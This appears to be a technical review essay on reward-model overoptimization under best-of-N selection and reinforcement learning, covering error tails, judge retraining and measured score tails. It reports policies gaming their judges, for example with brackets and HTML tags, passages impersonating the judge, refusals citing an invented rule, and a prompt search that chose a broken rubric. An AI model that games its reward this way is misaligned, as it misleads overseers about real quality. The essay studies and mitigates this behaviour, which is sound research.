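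That conclusion depends on measuring optimization by the threshold. The share of outputs that score above t is also approximately $t^{-\alpha}$, so a threshold of 10 keeps about 1 output in 100 when α = 2 and 1 in 1,000 when α = 3. The difference disappears when the shares are equal, and the top 1 percent has an average quality of about 0.01 for either value of α. Changing α mostly stretches the errors without changing their order, and best-of-N uses only the order. Quality therefore still collapses as N grows, but a lighter tail doesn't make it collapse at a smaller N.

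### Errors that average zero

Light-tailed errors are not necessarily safe, even if they average zero at every level of quality and the judge therefore favours neither good nor bad answers. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote, in which quality V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

The footnote states that average quality above a threshold t goes to 0 as t rises. The limit is actually 1. An output outside the noisy band can pass a high threshold only if its quality is at least t, and the chance of that falls like $e^{-t^2/2}$. An output inside the band needs an error of t − v, and the chance of that falls only like

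$$e^{-(t-v)^2/8} = e^{-t^2/8}\; e^{tv/4}\; e^{-v^2/8}.$$

Nearly everything that passes therefore comes from the band. But the factor $e^{tv/4}$ gives more weight to the better outputs within the band, and this effect strengthens as t rises, pushing quality towards the band's upper edge.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs that pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
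| 5 | 1 in 190 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1 in 10²² | 0.77 |

The correction fits the order of priority above. The spread is the same throughout the band, so the tie goes to the highest quality.

The counterexample's conclusion still holds. If every output had this normal error, average quality would grow without bound as selection tightened, but here its limit is at most 1. Average quality also falls by more than half between keeping the top 37 percent and keeping the top 5 percent, a level of selection that a real developer could easily apply. The limit can also be much lower than 1. If the noisy band ran from −3 to −2 instead, average quality would approach −2 by the same reasoning.

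### Dependence in real judges

Independent normal noise can't explain the rise and fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues measured light-tailed scores in other reward models, and they think dependence between error and quality explains the fall. They suggest that a policy optimized for high error may produce features that raise the judge's score but that people dislike. They also allow that the judges in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

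A reasoning judge's errors could plausibly vary more on wrong answers than on right ones. Right solutions to a problem often look alike, while wrong ones range from gibberish to fluent, confident work with a single mistake, such as Wang's picture-counting answer, which has tidy steps and a wrong total. A judge that responds partly to fluency would score some wrong answers very low and others very high.

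Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on up to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a policy, mostly in mathematics. In 71 percent of cases, right answers scored higher on average and wrong answers' scores varied more. Their normal model predicts a rise followed by a fall under these conditions. One of the six reward models was an exception on competition mathematics, where its scores varied more for right answers.

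With scores pooled over problems, the implied turning point N* for one judge is about 20 on a Llama model's answers to grade-school problems and more than 10⁴⁰ on the older Pythia model's answers to competition problems. Both figures are only illustrative, because best-of-N compares answers to the same problem, not answers to different problems.

The 71 percent probably overstates the danger. Very low scores can widen the spread for wrong answers, but best-of-N selects from the upper tail. On the grade-school problems, where wrong answers usually had the most extra spread, all six judges' scores for wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side than on the high side. Average accuracy over all problems was also still rising at N = 8,192 for the four judges whose overall results the paper tabulates, so most of the predicted reversals either hadn't happened by then or were too small to outweigh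 the gains on other problems.

For judges that only accept or reject, dependence shows up as a difference between how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. *SLMJury* (2026) compares small language models as judges and finds that, for the best three, 60 to 65 percent of errors were acceptances of wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. One specialized reward model showed the opposite pattern, rejecting 39 percent of right answers but accepting only 2 percent of wrong ones, some of which researchers had made by corrupting right answers.

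The same review reports evidence that style affects reward. Researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Rephrasing the policy's answers removed 43 percent of the gain in reward.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. The paper also tested majority voting, with one of the eight judges drawn at random for each vote. Going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. If a policy is right 20 percent of the time, about 31 percent of its accepted answers are right with either one vote or nine. On a set of graduate-level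 science questions, however, the extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

Error can also depend on which policy wrote the answer. In the same study, 16 of 19 reward models scored wrong answers above a fixed threshold more often when they came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than when they came from the 8-billion-parameter version. The difference disappeared when the researchers reset the threshold for each policy so that the same share of right answers passed. The reward models gave the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong, so they were no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

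A maximum score also changes what happens to accuracy at large N. If a judge scores answers by votes out of eight, no wrong answer can score above a right one that has all eight. Once N is large enough that the samples usually include answers with all eight votes, best-of-N picks among those answers at random, and accuracy levels off at the share of them that are right. Suppose the policy is right 20 percent of the time, and 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones get all eight votes. Accuracy then levels off at 43 percent, however widely the scores of the other wrong answers vary. It can level off below the starting 20 percent only if wrong answers are more likely than right ones to get all eight votes.

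## Whether errors grow far from the judge's training data

A judge can fail badly if its errors depend on the answer, but that alone doesn't explain why its largest errors would fall on high-scoring outputs. Extremal Goodhart's explanation is that these outputs are unlike those the judge learned from, and that judges are less reliable on unfamiliar outputs. Whether this holds depends partly on how unfamiliar the outputs are.

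The starting policy produces rare kinds of output once in a thousand or once in a million samples, and it practically never produces novel kinds. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most N, so a kind that appears once in 100,000 samples makes up at most 1 percent of what best-of-1,000 selects. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes some of the current policy's outputs more likely and the next update starts from there. After thousands of updates, the policy may typically produce outputs that the starting policy would never have produced.

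### What a low average error guarantees

Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between outputs from the starting policy or a similar one. Training minimizes an average loss, so each kind of output counts in proportion to how often it appears. A set of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 outputs, so it has an 18 percent chance of including a kind that appears once in 10,000 outputs. The reward model may still score that kind accurately by generalizing from other outputs, but the training data do little to ensure this.

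Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's outputs, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{E_{\pi_0}[X^2]}$, is 0.01. The judge could be off by 0.01 on every output, or exactly right on 9,999 outputs in 10,000 and off by 1 on the other.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this quantity to limit the judge's error under any other policy π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

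$$E_\pi|X| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}, \qquad C(\pi) = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The coefficient C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. A large C means the starting policy covers π's outputs poorly. For best-of-N, C is about N/2, so the average error is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/2}$. For a policy that often produces novel outputs, C is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

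Their main theorem on best-of-N limits how far its average quality can fall short of that of some better policy π*:

$$E_{\pi^*}[V] - E_{\text{best-of-}N}[V] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(\pi^*)\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor, and N must be at least a constant times C(π*) log(1/ε). The first term covers the risk that none of the N samples is as good as what π* would produce. The second covers the harm from judge errors, which grows with N because each additional sample is another chance for a large error.

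Suppose the starting policy is right 20 percent of the time, and π* gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the starting policy. Each right answer is then five times as likely as before, so C(π*) is 5. The table sets the hidden constant to 1 and ε to 0.01. The last column is for one judge with this ε. The judge scores right answers 0.999 and wrong answers 0, except for certain wrong answers, making up 1 output in 10,000, which it scores 1. Those are its only large errors.

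| N | First term | Second term | Bound on the loss | Accuracy with the example judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 99% |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 37% |

The example judge has an AUC of 0.9999, but once the samples are likely to include one of its rare errors, it usually selects that error. With N = 50,000 samples, accuracy is below 1 percent.

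Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. For any N, some judge with the given ε makes best-of-N lose about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. In a companion theorem for answers that are either right or wrong, the first term shrinks exponentially with N, so the best guarantee in this example comes at a few dozen samples instead of a few hundred.

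Real judges can do much better than the worst case. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to select among a small language model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. At N = 8,192, the smallest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy to 5.6 percent below the starting policy's. The three larger ones raised it by 4 to 13 percent, although at that N the bound guarantees nothing unless ε is tiny. A selection rule with a chi-squared penalty eliminated the accuracy loss with the smallest reward model and did about as well as best-of-N with the others. These results are for the best penalty strength, which a developer without an answer key would have to guess.

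### Why search is worse than a random shift

A judge can be less accurate on unfamiliar outputs without being biased in their favour. If a policy changed for reasons unrelated to the score, the judge would overrate some of its new outputs and underrate others, and the average error could stay near zero. Optimizing for the score instead selects outputs that the judge overrates. Suppose a policy could adopt any of 100 new styles, all equally good, and the judge's errors on them are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing the highest-scoring style would give an average error of about 2.5, compared with 0 for a style chosen at random.

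Search also favours unfamiliar outputs when the judge's errors on them vary more. Suppose all outputs are equally good, 1 percent of them are unfamiliar, and the judge's errors are normally distributed with mean 0. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar outputs and 1 for unfamiliar ones, 88 percent of the outputs that score at least 2 points above average are unfamiliar. Extreme scores can therefore lie far from the training data (step 2 of the argument) because errors are larger there (step 3).

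*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a search that found an error of this kind. One model rewrote a second model's prompt to bring the second model's 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The second model's replies then contained no usable ratings, so the evaluation program filled in a 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the typical reference rating, the average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as the best. The flaw was in the evaluation program, not in a learned judge, but the mechanism is the same. Few random edits would have triggered the flaw, but a search that keeps whatever scores best can select a prompt that exploits it after finding just one.

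### Evidence from the best answers and from unfamiliar ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how much it matters where in the quality range a judge makes its mistakes. In their model, the score depends only on quality, and both are uniform between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. The judge can rank outputs wrongly but adds no random noise. Under the ideal KL-penalized policy, average quality is then

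$$\frac{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du},$$

where Q(u) is the quality curve. The exponential weight makes the top of the curve matter most. The KL divergence depends only on β, so judges with different mistakes are easy to compare.

At β = 0.02, the divergence is 2.9 nats, about the same as for best-of-50. Optimizing against a perfect judge gives an average quality of 0.98. A judge that ranks the top 10 percent of outputs correctly and the other 90 percent in reverse order gives 0.97, although it ranks only 19 percent of all pairs correctly. A judge that ranks the bottom half correctly and the top half in reverse order gets 75 percent of pairs right but gives 0.52, hardly better than a random output.

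This calculation shows that errors on the best outputs matter most, but it doesn't show that judges make larger errors there. It also covers only outputs that the starting policy sometimes produces. The training experiments in *Chasing the Tail* went further by using answers from stronger models to improve the judge. The judge checked answers to medical questions against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing two answers and adding criteria that distinguished them.

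With the original rubrics, the trained policy won 21.7 percent of comparisons against a stronger model. Refining the rubrics raised this to 22.4 percent with one pair of good answers, 26.5 percent with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4 percent with four pairs from a diverse set of excellent answers. GPT-4.1 both refined the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which could have inflated these gains. But the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.30 with the original rubrics to 0.35 with the diverse set.

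Wahi reports that a judge was less accurate outside the examples used to tune it. Its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 80 percent of the 15 code directories in the tuning set, but only 52 percent of all 54 directories. If it still matched 12 of the 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. Experts provided the reference ratings for the 15 directories, but a model provided them for the other 39, so some of the drop may come from the change in labels. The result also concerns overfitting to a very small sample, not a policy moving away from the judge's training data.

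*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides better evidence about novel outputs, from a run in which the policy drifted into producing brackets and HTML tags. The judge in that run was given the correct answers, so many ordinary mistakes should have been easy to detect, but unusual formatting still raised the scores.

Ackermann and colleagues, who ran the experiment, expect exploits on sharp peaks of the score because if two answers are nearly the same, and so similar in true quality, a judge that gives them very different scores must be wrong about at least one. In the run with the brackets and tags, the size of the policy's gradient, an indirect measure of this sharpness, increased when the exploitation began.

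Another of their experiments suggests that distance alone doesn't determine how large the errors are. They trained a one-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts and repeatedly measured how well the judge predicted a gold judge's preferences between the policy's current outputs. They trained in stages, resetting the KL penalty between them to measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one, so the policy could keep moving away from its starting point. Late in each stage, after the reward levelled off, the judge's predictions became more accurate, and the next stage began with a more accurate judge. The final policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 78 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent under an ordinary KL penalty.

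Ackermann and colleagues also found that strong gradient regularization could lead a policy to outputs on which a weak judge was more accurate than on its own training distribution. Errors therefore need not grow with distance from the training data. They also depend on the direction in which the policy moves, and an unrestricted search for high scores tends to move it towards outputs that the judge scores wrongly.

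### Failures among ordinary answers

A policy can also exploit a judge without producing anything unusual. Wang found that the exploits were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes that the judges already accepted before training. Zhou's four-billion-parameter judge accepted 65 percent of wrong answers at the start.

With a false-positive rate this high, a policy can exploit the judge while staying close to its starting distribution. Suppose a policy is right 20 percent of the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and 65 percent of wrong ones. The judge then accepts 72 percent of all answers. A new policy that gives only the accepted answers, in the same proportions as before, gets a perfect score with a KL divergence of just log(1/0.72), or 0.33 nats. About 72 percent of its answers are wrong, so the judge's average error rises from 0.52 to 0.72, even though the starting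 policy commonly gives every one of these answers.

A failure is strictly extremal if optimization leads to a kind of output that was rare or absent before, and the judge makes larger errors on it than on ordinary outputs. The brackets and HTML tags seem to meet this definition. So do the passages impersonating the judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, and the refusals citing an invented rule in the one by Liu and colleagues. A wrong sum in an otherwise ordinary solution doesn't meet it if the judge accepted such solutions just as readily before training.

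Best-of-N can cause extremal failure only through outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. A developer could in principle find the judge's errors on these outputs in advance by labelling enough of the policy's samples. This would take tens of thousands of labels for the example judge, which errs on 1 output in 10,000, whereas a few hundred would be enough to show that a judge accepts 65 percent of wrong answers. No practical number of samples from the starting policy would show how a judge responds to novel outputs.

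### Retraining the judge on the policy's current outputs

One way to handle novel outputs is to collect new labels as the policy changes and retrain the judge on them. *EvoRS* (2026) notes that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs doesn't ensure that its scores will still be informative once the policy has changed.

The coverage bound shows how retraining helps. With best-of-64, the judge's average error can be as large as 5.7ε. A developer could instead train the policy to imitate best-of-8, retrain the judge until its root-mean-square error on the new policy's outputs is again ε, and then apply best-of-8 to that policy. This lowers the limit on the average error to 2.1ε, because the selected outputs stay closer to those the judge was retrained on.

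In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge chose the better one. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter judge on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against that judge.

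In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. The main comparison restarted the policy from its original version each round, and by the fourth round gold scores stayed positive at such distances, even when each new judge trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons. The improvement therefore didn't depend on having more data, though combining the comparisons from all rounds worked even better.

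A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round of retraining, and most methods improved little after the third. In every round, the mismatch between the judge's scores and the gold scores first shrank and then grew as the policy moved further away. Retraining therefore extended the range in which the judge was reliable, but the policy could still move outside that range.

Training against a better judge also couldn't always repair a policy that had already exploited an earlier judge. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its outputs had become less varied, so further training had less to select from. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies worked better on average, but the most damaged runs didn't recover. Restarting from the original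 policy was the most reliable approach, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

These experiments used small models, and the labels came directly from the gold judge. Human labels contain mistakes, and retraining can't correct an error that the labellers also make.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reviews more recent results from robotics and driving. In one study, researchers retrained a reward model on a robot's own attempts at two tasks. After two rounds, the robot's success rates rose from 64 to 84 percent and from 60 to 86 percent, which was 8 to 12 percentage points better than with a fixed reward model. In another study, an agent revised the rubric of a judge that scored reasoning about driving and asked human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy's reasoning score rose from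 68 to 83 with the same training budget.

Revising a judge's prompt without new human judgments may achieve much less. Wahi tried four successive rewordings of the code-rating prompt, including stricter definitions and rules for known defects. None improved on the original prompt's 46 percent agreement with the reference ratings. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 52 percent, a gain of only three directories out of 54.

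Another approach adds penalties for specific exploits as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks for suspicious patterns in the policy's current outputs, especially those that are becoming more common during training. It turns each pattern that appears in several outputs into a written criterion, and a judge penalizes later outputs that meet it. This can work only for exploits that the language model recognizes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on exploitation that is harder to detect.

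## Measured score tails of existing judges

The theorems tie the outcome of strong selection to the upper tail, so several groups have measured the tails of real judges' scores. They collect outputs, have a judge score them and examine the highest scores. This is difficult because a sample contains few extreme scores and a score alone doesn't show how large the judge's error is.

### Reading a tail from a sample

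A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the share of outputs that score above s, plotted against s. Exponential scores produce a straight line, normal scores produce a line that steepens, and heavy-tailed scores produce a line that flattens. For a Pareto tail with exponent 3, the slope is −3/s, which is −0.3 at a score of 10 and −0.03 at 100.

A Q–Q plot shows each score against the value a reference distribution would have at the same rank. If the reference fits, the points lie on a straight line. With an exponential reference, a curve that bends down at the top suggests a light tail, and a curve whose slope keeps growing suggests a heavy one.

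The Hill estimator turns the top of the sample into a number. It takes the K highest scores and averages the logarithm of each one's ratio to the next score down the list, the (K+1)th:

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{U_{(i)}}{U_{(K+1)}}.$$

The estimate settles near 1/a over a range of K if the tail falls like $s^{-a}$, but drifts towards zero as K shrinks if the tail is light. It also depends on where zero lies on the score scale. A score of 20 against one of 10 contributes log 2, or 0.69, but after adding 100 to every score, the same pair contributes 0.09. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a reward model's scores, so its zero is arbitrary.

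### Scores, errors and ceilings

The theorems concern the tail of the error X, but without an answer key researchers can observe only the score U. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score is strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because a heavy-tailed error would make the score heavy-tailed too unless heavy-tailed quality happened to cancel it. A heavy-tailed score is more ambiguous, since the heavy tail may come from quality rather than error.

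An answer key makes the problem easier because a wrong answer has V = 0, so its score is its error. Gui and colleagues recommend drawing the log-survival plot from wrong answers alone. But even a perfect measurement of the score's tail wouldn't be enough to predict what best-of-N does, because exponentiating normally distributed scores makes them log-normal, and so heavy-tailed, without changing which answer best-of-N selects.

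Many judges return a score between 0 and 1, which can't be heavy-tailed in the usual sense. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the term differently for such judges. It assumes that the gap between a score and the maximum is smaller than g with probability of about $g^{1/\kappa}$, and calls the tail heavy when κ is large. The share of outputs scoring above 0.9 is then about 1 in 100,000 at κ = 0.2, 1 in 10 at κ = 1, and 46 percent at κ = 3. A heavy tail here means that many outputs score just below the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning, where a few outputs score far above the rest. The Hill estimator still applies if the score U is transformed to 1/(1 − U), which has a Pareto tail with exponent 1/κ.

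### Quality by rank

The quality curve Q(u) avoids all these difficulties, but it requires labels. It depends only on the order of the scores, so shifting or rescaling them doesn't change it, and it directly measures whether high-ranked outputs are good. Best-of-N averages this curve with weight $N u^{N-1}$. Half of that weight lies above $u = 2^{-1/N}$, which is the 98.9th percentile for N = 64 and the 99.93rd for N = 1,000.

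Gui and colleagues also work out what one more sample is worth. Going from N to N + 1 samples changes average quality by

$$\int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

The new sample changes the result only if it ranks above the current best, and the change is the difference in Q between the two ranks. The factor $u^N$ is the probability that the first N outputs all rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one ranks above u. Their product is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of the hundredth sample depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th percentile.

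They use this to prove that best-of-N quality, as a function of N, changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q has a single peak, the first N at which another sample fails to help is the best N overall. A developer with 32 labelled answers to each question can calculate average accuracy exactly for every N up to 32 by averaging over all the ways to draw N of them.

### Light tails in two reward models

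In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements aimed at this question. They chose two reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark: an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat.

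The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens were close to normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts were also close to normal, with an exponential Q–Q plot that bent downwards and a Hill estimate that never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal one, with an outlier at the end, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of the range, as it would for a tail like $s^{-5}$. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's texts because Llama is a more reasonable starting policy than a random one.

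Sampling reaches only a short way into a tail, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method from jailbreak research that repeatedly swaps tokens, using the judge's gradients to choose promising replacements. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. The probability of Llama generating that sequence is about $e^{-1340}$.

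A policy that produced the sequence 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaved like Llama, would raise the average score by 0.019 points with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. (The paper gives the gain as 0.026, which doesn't match its own inputs.) Keeping only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would produce the same divergence. The paper's theorem allows exploits with almost no divergence when scores are heavy-tailed, but they require far larger scores than this search found. A stronger search might still find such scores.

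### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues had up to 10,000 answers to each problem, sorted into right and wrong. For a Pythia model's answers to competition mathematics problems, they fitted nine families of distributions to the scores and tested each fit. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork judge, the normal distribution passed the test for 45 percent of the sets of right answers and 23 percent of the sets of wrong ones. The Student-t distribution, which can have heavy tails, did about the same, at 44 and 27 percent. A skewed normal distribution did better, at 65 and 43 percent. For this judge, most of the departure from normality seems to be skew rather than heavy tails.

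The average accuracy they report also hides a decline on some problems. With an eight-billion-parameter Skywork judge, accuracy over all problems rose from 33 percent at N = 32 to 39 percent at N = 8,192, but it fell from 16 to 5 percent on the problems where they found reward hacking. I would not read too much into the size of that fall, because these are the problems on which search did harm. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 also usually contains the pool's highest-scoring answer, so a single wrong answer with the top score can be enough to make the judge choose wrongly.

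### Sixty-five combinations of judge and task

Gui and colleagues ran the broadest test, using a public dataset called PPE. The test covers five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, Python programming and following precise instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, wrote the answers, and thirteen reward models scored them, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task.

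For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six combinations, all in programming. A deliberately crude judge that rewards only length failed this test on all five tasks, so the test can detect a bad judge outside programming.

| Judge, on programming | Pairs ranked correctly | Top four minus average, in points | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in points |
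|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Four of the six judges ranked fewer than half of all pairs correctly, so selection hurt from the second sample onwards. These judges were bad at ranking programs in general, so their failure isn't extremal. The theory concerns judges that rank well overall but fail at the top, and hardly any appear in this dataset.

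Starling-7B is the same reward model whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be light-tailed on Llama's texts. On programs, choosing the one it scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 points worse than choosing at random. The two groups used different kinds of text, so the results don't conflict, but light-tailed scores on one kind of text offer little assurance about another.

The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more often accompanied by an explanation outside the code. These correlations don't establish what caused the high scores. Results also depended on which model wrote the answers. Eurus-7B's top-four answers were 13 points better than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did, so the same judge on the same task can be safe with one policy and harmful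 with another.

### A failure caused by formatting

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues controlled the candidate answers by having a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model write 256 for each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 grade-school problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of the four showed a statistically clear decline on either problem set.

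When the judges scored answers without being given the question, accuracy eventually fell in one case, the Tulu 3 judge on competition problems. It peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower by N = 256 (95 percent interval 3.2 to 8.8). Among the top 1 percent of answers by score, accuracy was 5.4 points above average when the judge was given the question and 3.1 points below average when it was not.

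Two controls count against the obvious explanation that a judge can't grade an answer without seeing the question. The decline shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers replaced the question with "[Question omitted]" and to 1.0 points when they attached the wrong question to each answer. Both declines could be due to chance. The failing condition differed from both controls in presenting the answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. This unfamiliar format seems likely to have contributed to the failure, which would fit the idea that judges err more on inputs unlike their training data. However, the experimenters supplied the unfamiliar input themselves rather than finding it through search.

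The failure also began below the extreme tail. A more exact estimate puts the peak at N = 3, which corresponds to quality starting to fall near the 75th percentile. A developer could have found this with a few labelled answers per problem.

### Choosing how hard to select

A developer with labelled answers can use the quality curve to limit N. Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each of the 65 combinations in half. If the top four answers were worse than average in one half, they capped N at the value that worked best there and measured the effect on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests.

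A cap chosen this way brought a clear gain in 9 of the 130 tests, eight in programming and one in science. The top-four statistic predicted these tests with an AUC of 0.983, so it almost always ranked a test where the cap helped above one where it didn't. The ordinary share of correctly ranked pairs did nearly as well, at 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. A statistic based only on the spread of the highest scores, without any labels, had an AUC of 0.355, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Following the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six bad ones.

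These results favour using labels over measuring the shape of the score distribution. They also suggest that for N up to 32, a developer loses little by checking only ordinary ranking accuracy on the task. The case for looking specifically at the top of the curve is stronger at larger N, where two judges with the same overall accuracy can behave very differently.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the same description by rank to tune the strength of selection. Its method, HedgeTune, uses labelled validation data to find the strength at which the derivative of average quality is zero. For example, if a procedure picks an output at quantile u with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, the derivative of average quality with respect to λ is the covariance between Q(u) and u among the selected outputs. The developer raises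 λ until this covariance falls to zero. The paper also proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution so that the strength of selection can vary smoothly instead of in steps of one sample.

The method of Hsu and colleagues needs no labels while it runs. For each prompt it draws N answers and estimates κ, the measure of crowding below the ceiling, from the $\sqrt N$ highest scores. It then sets

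$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate over all prompts, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to

$$\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{U}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As α approaches 1, this weighting becomes $e^{U/\lambda}$, the same as under a KL penalty. At α = 2 it is linear in the score, as under a chi-squared penalty. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is 148 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential weighting, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2. The method therefore favors high-scoring answers more strongly when high scores are rare than when they are common.

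Hsu and colleagues compared best-of-N, a linear weighting and their own adaptive method using four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, drawing up to 1,024 answers per prompt from pools of 4,096. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems and one of college mathematics and chemistry questions. On many combinations of reward model and task, best-of-N raised accuracy at first and then lowered it, while the linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally avoided the decline and reached a higher peak than the linear weighting, though on some combinations it only matched the better of the other two. They found the same pattern on open-ended instructions, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality.

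Declines were much more common here than in the experiments by Gui and colleagues. Larger values of N explain at most part of the difference, since the Qwen experiment went up to 256 on similar mathematics problems. The choice of judges probably matters more. One of the four judges here was the 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model, and Huang and colleagues had found that a reward model of that size lowered accuracy below its starting level.

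I doubt that crowding is a reliable warning sign. The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 18 percent at N = 1,024 and 38 percent at N = 50. A judge that correctly gives many good answers nearly full marks would also look heavy-tailed by this measure, despite posing no danger. The analysis behind the method bounds the harm using the judge's average error over all outputs, so it doesn't establish that errors are larger where scores crowd together. Gui and colleagues could not include the method in their comparison because their dataset lacked scores with a known maximum.

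### Defects that no pool reveals

All these measurements share a limit, which Gui and colleagues state as a lemma. Take two judges whose quality curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of outputs. If quality lies between 0 and 1, their average quality under best-of-N differs by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N \le N\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the chance that at least one of the N samples falls in the top fraction δ. If none does, the two judges perform identically. The difference therefore stays small until N approaches 1/δ.

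If the 0.1 percent of outputs that a judge scores highest are all wrong, this can lower accuracy by at most 3 points at N = 32, but by up to 63 points at N = 1,000. A 3-point drop would be easy to miss in the PPE data, where the 95 percent interval for Eurus-7B's decline ran from 1.8 to 10.0 points.

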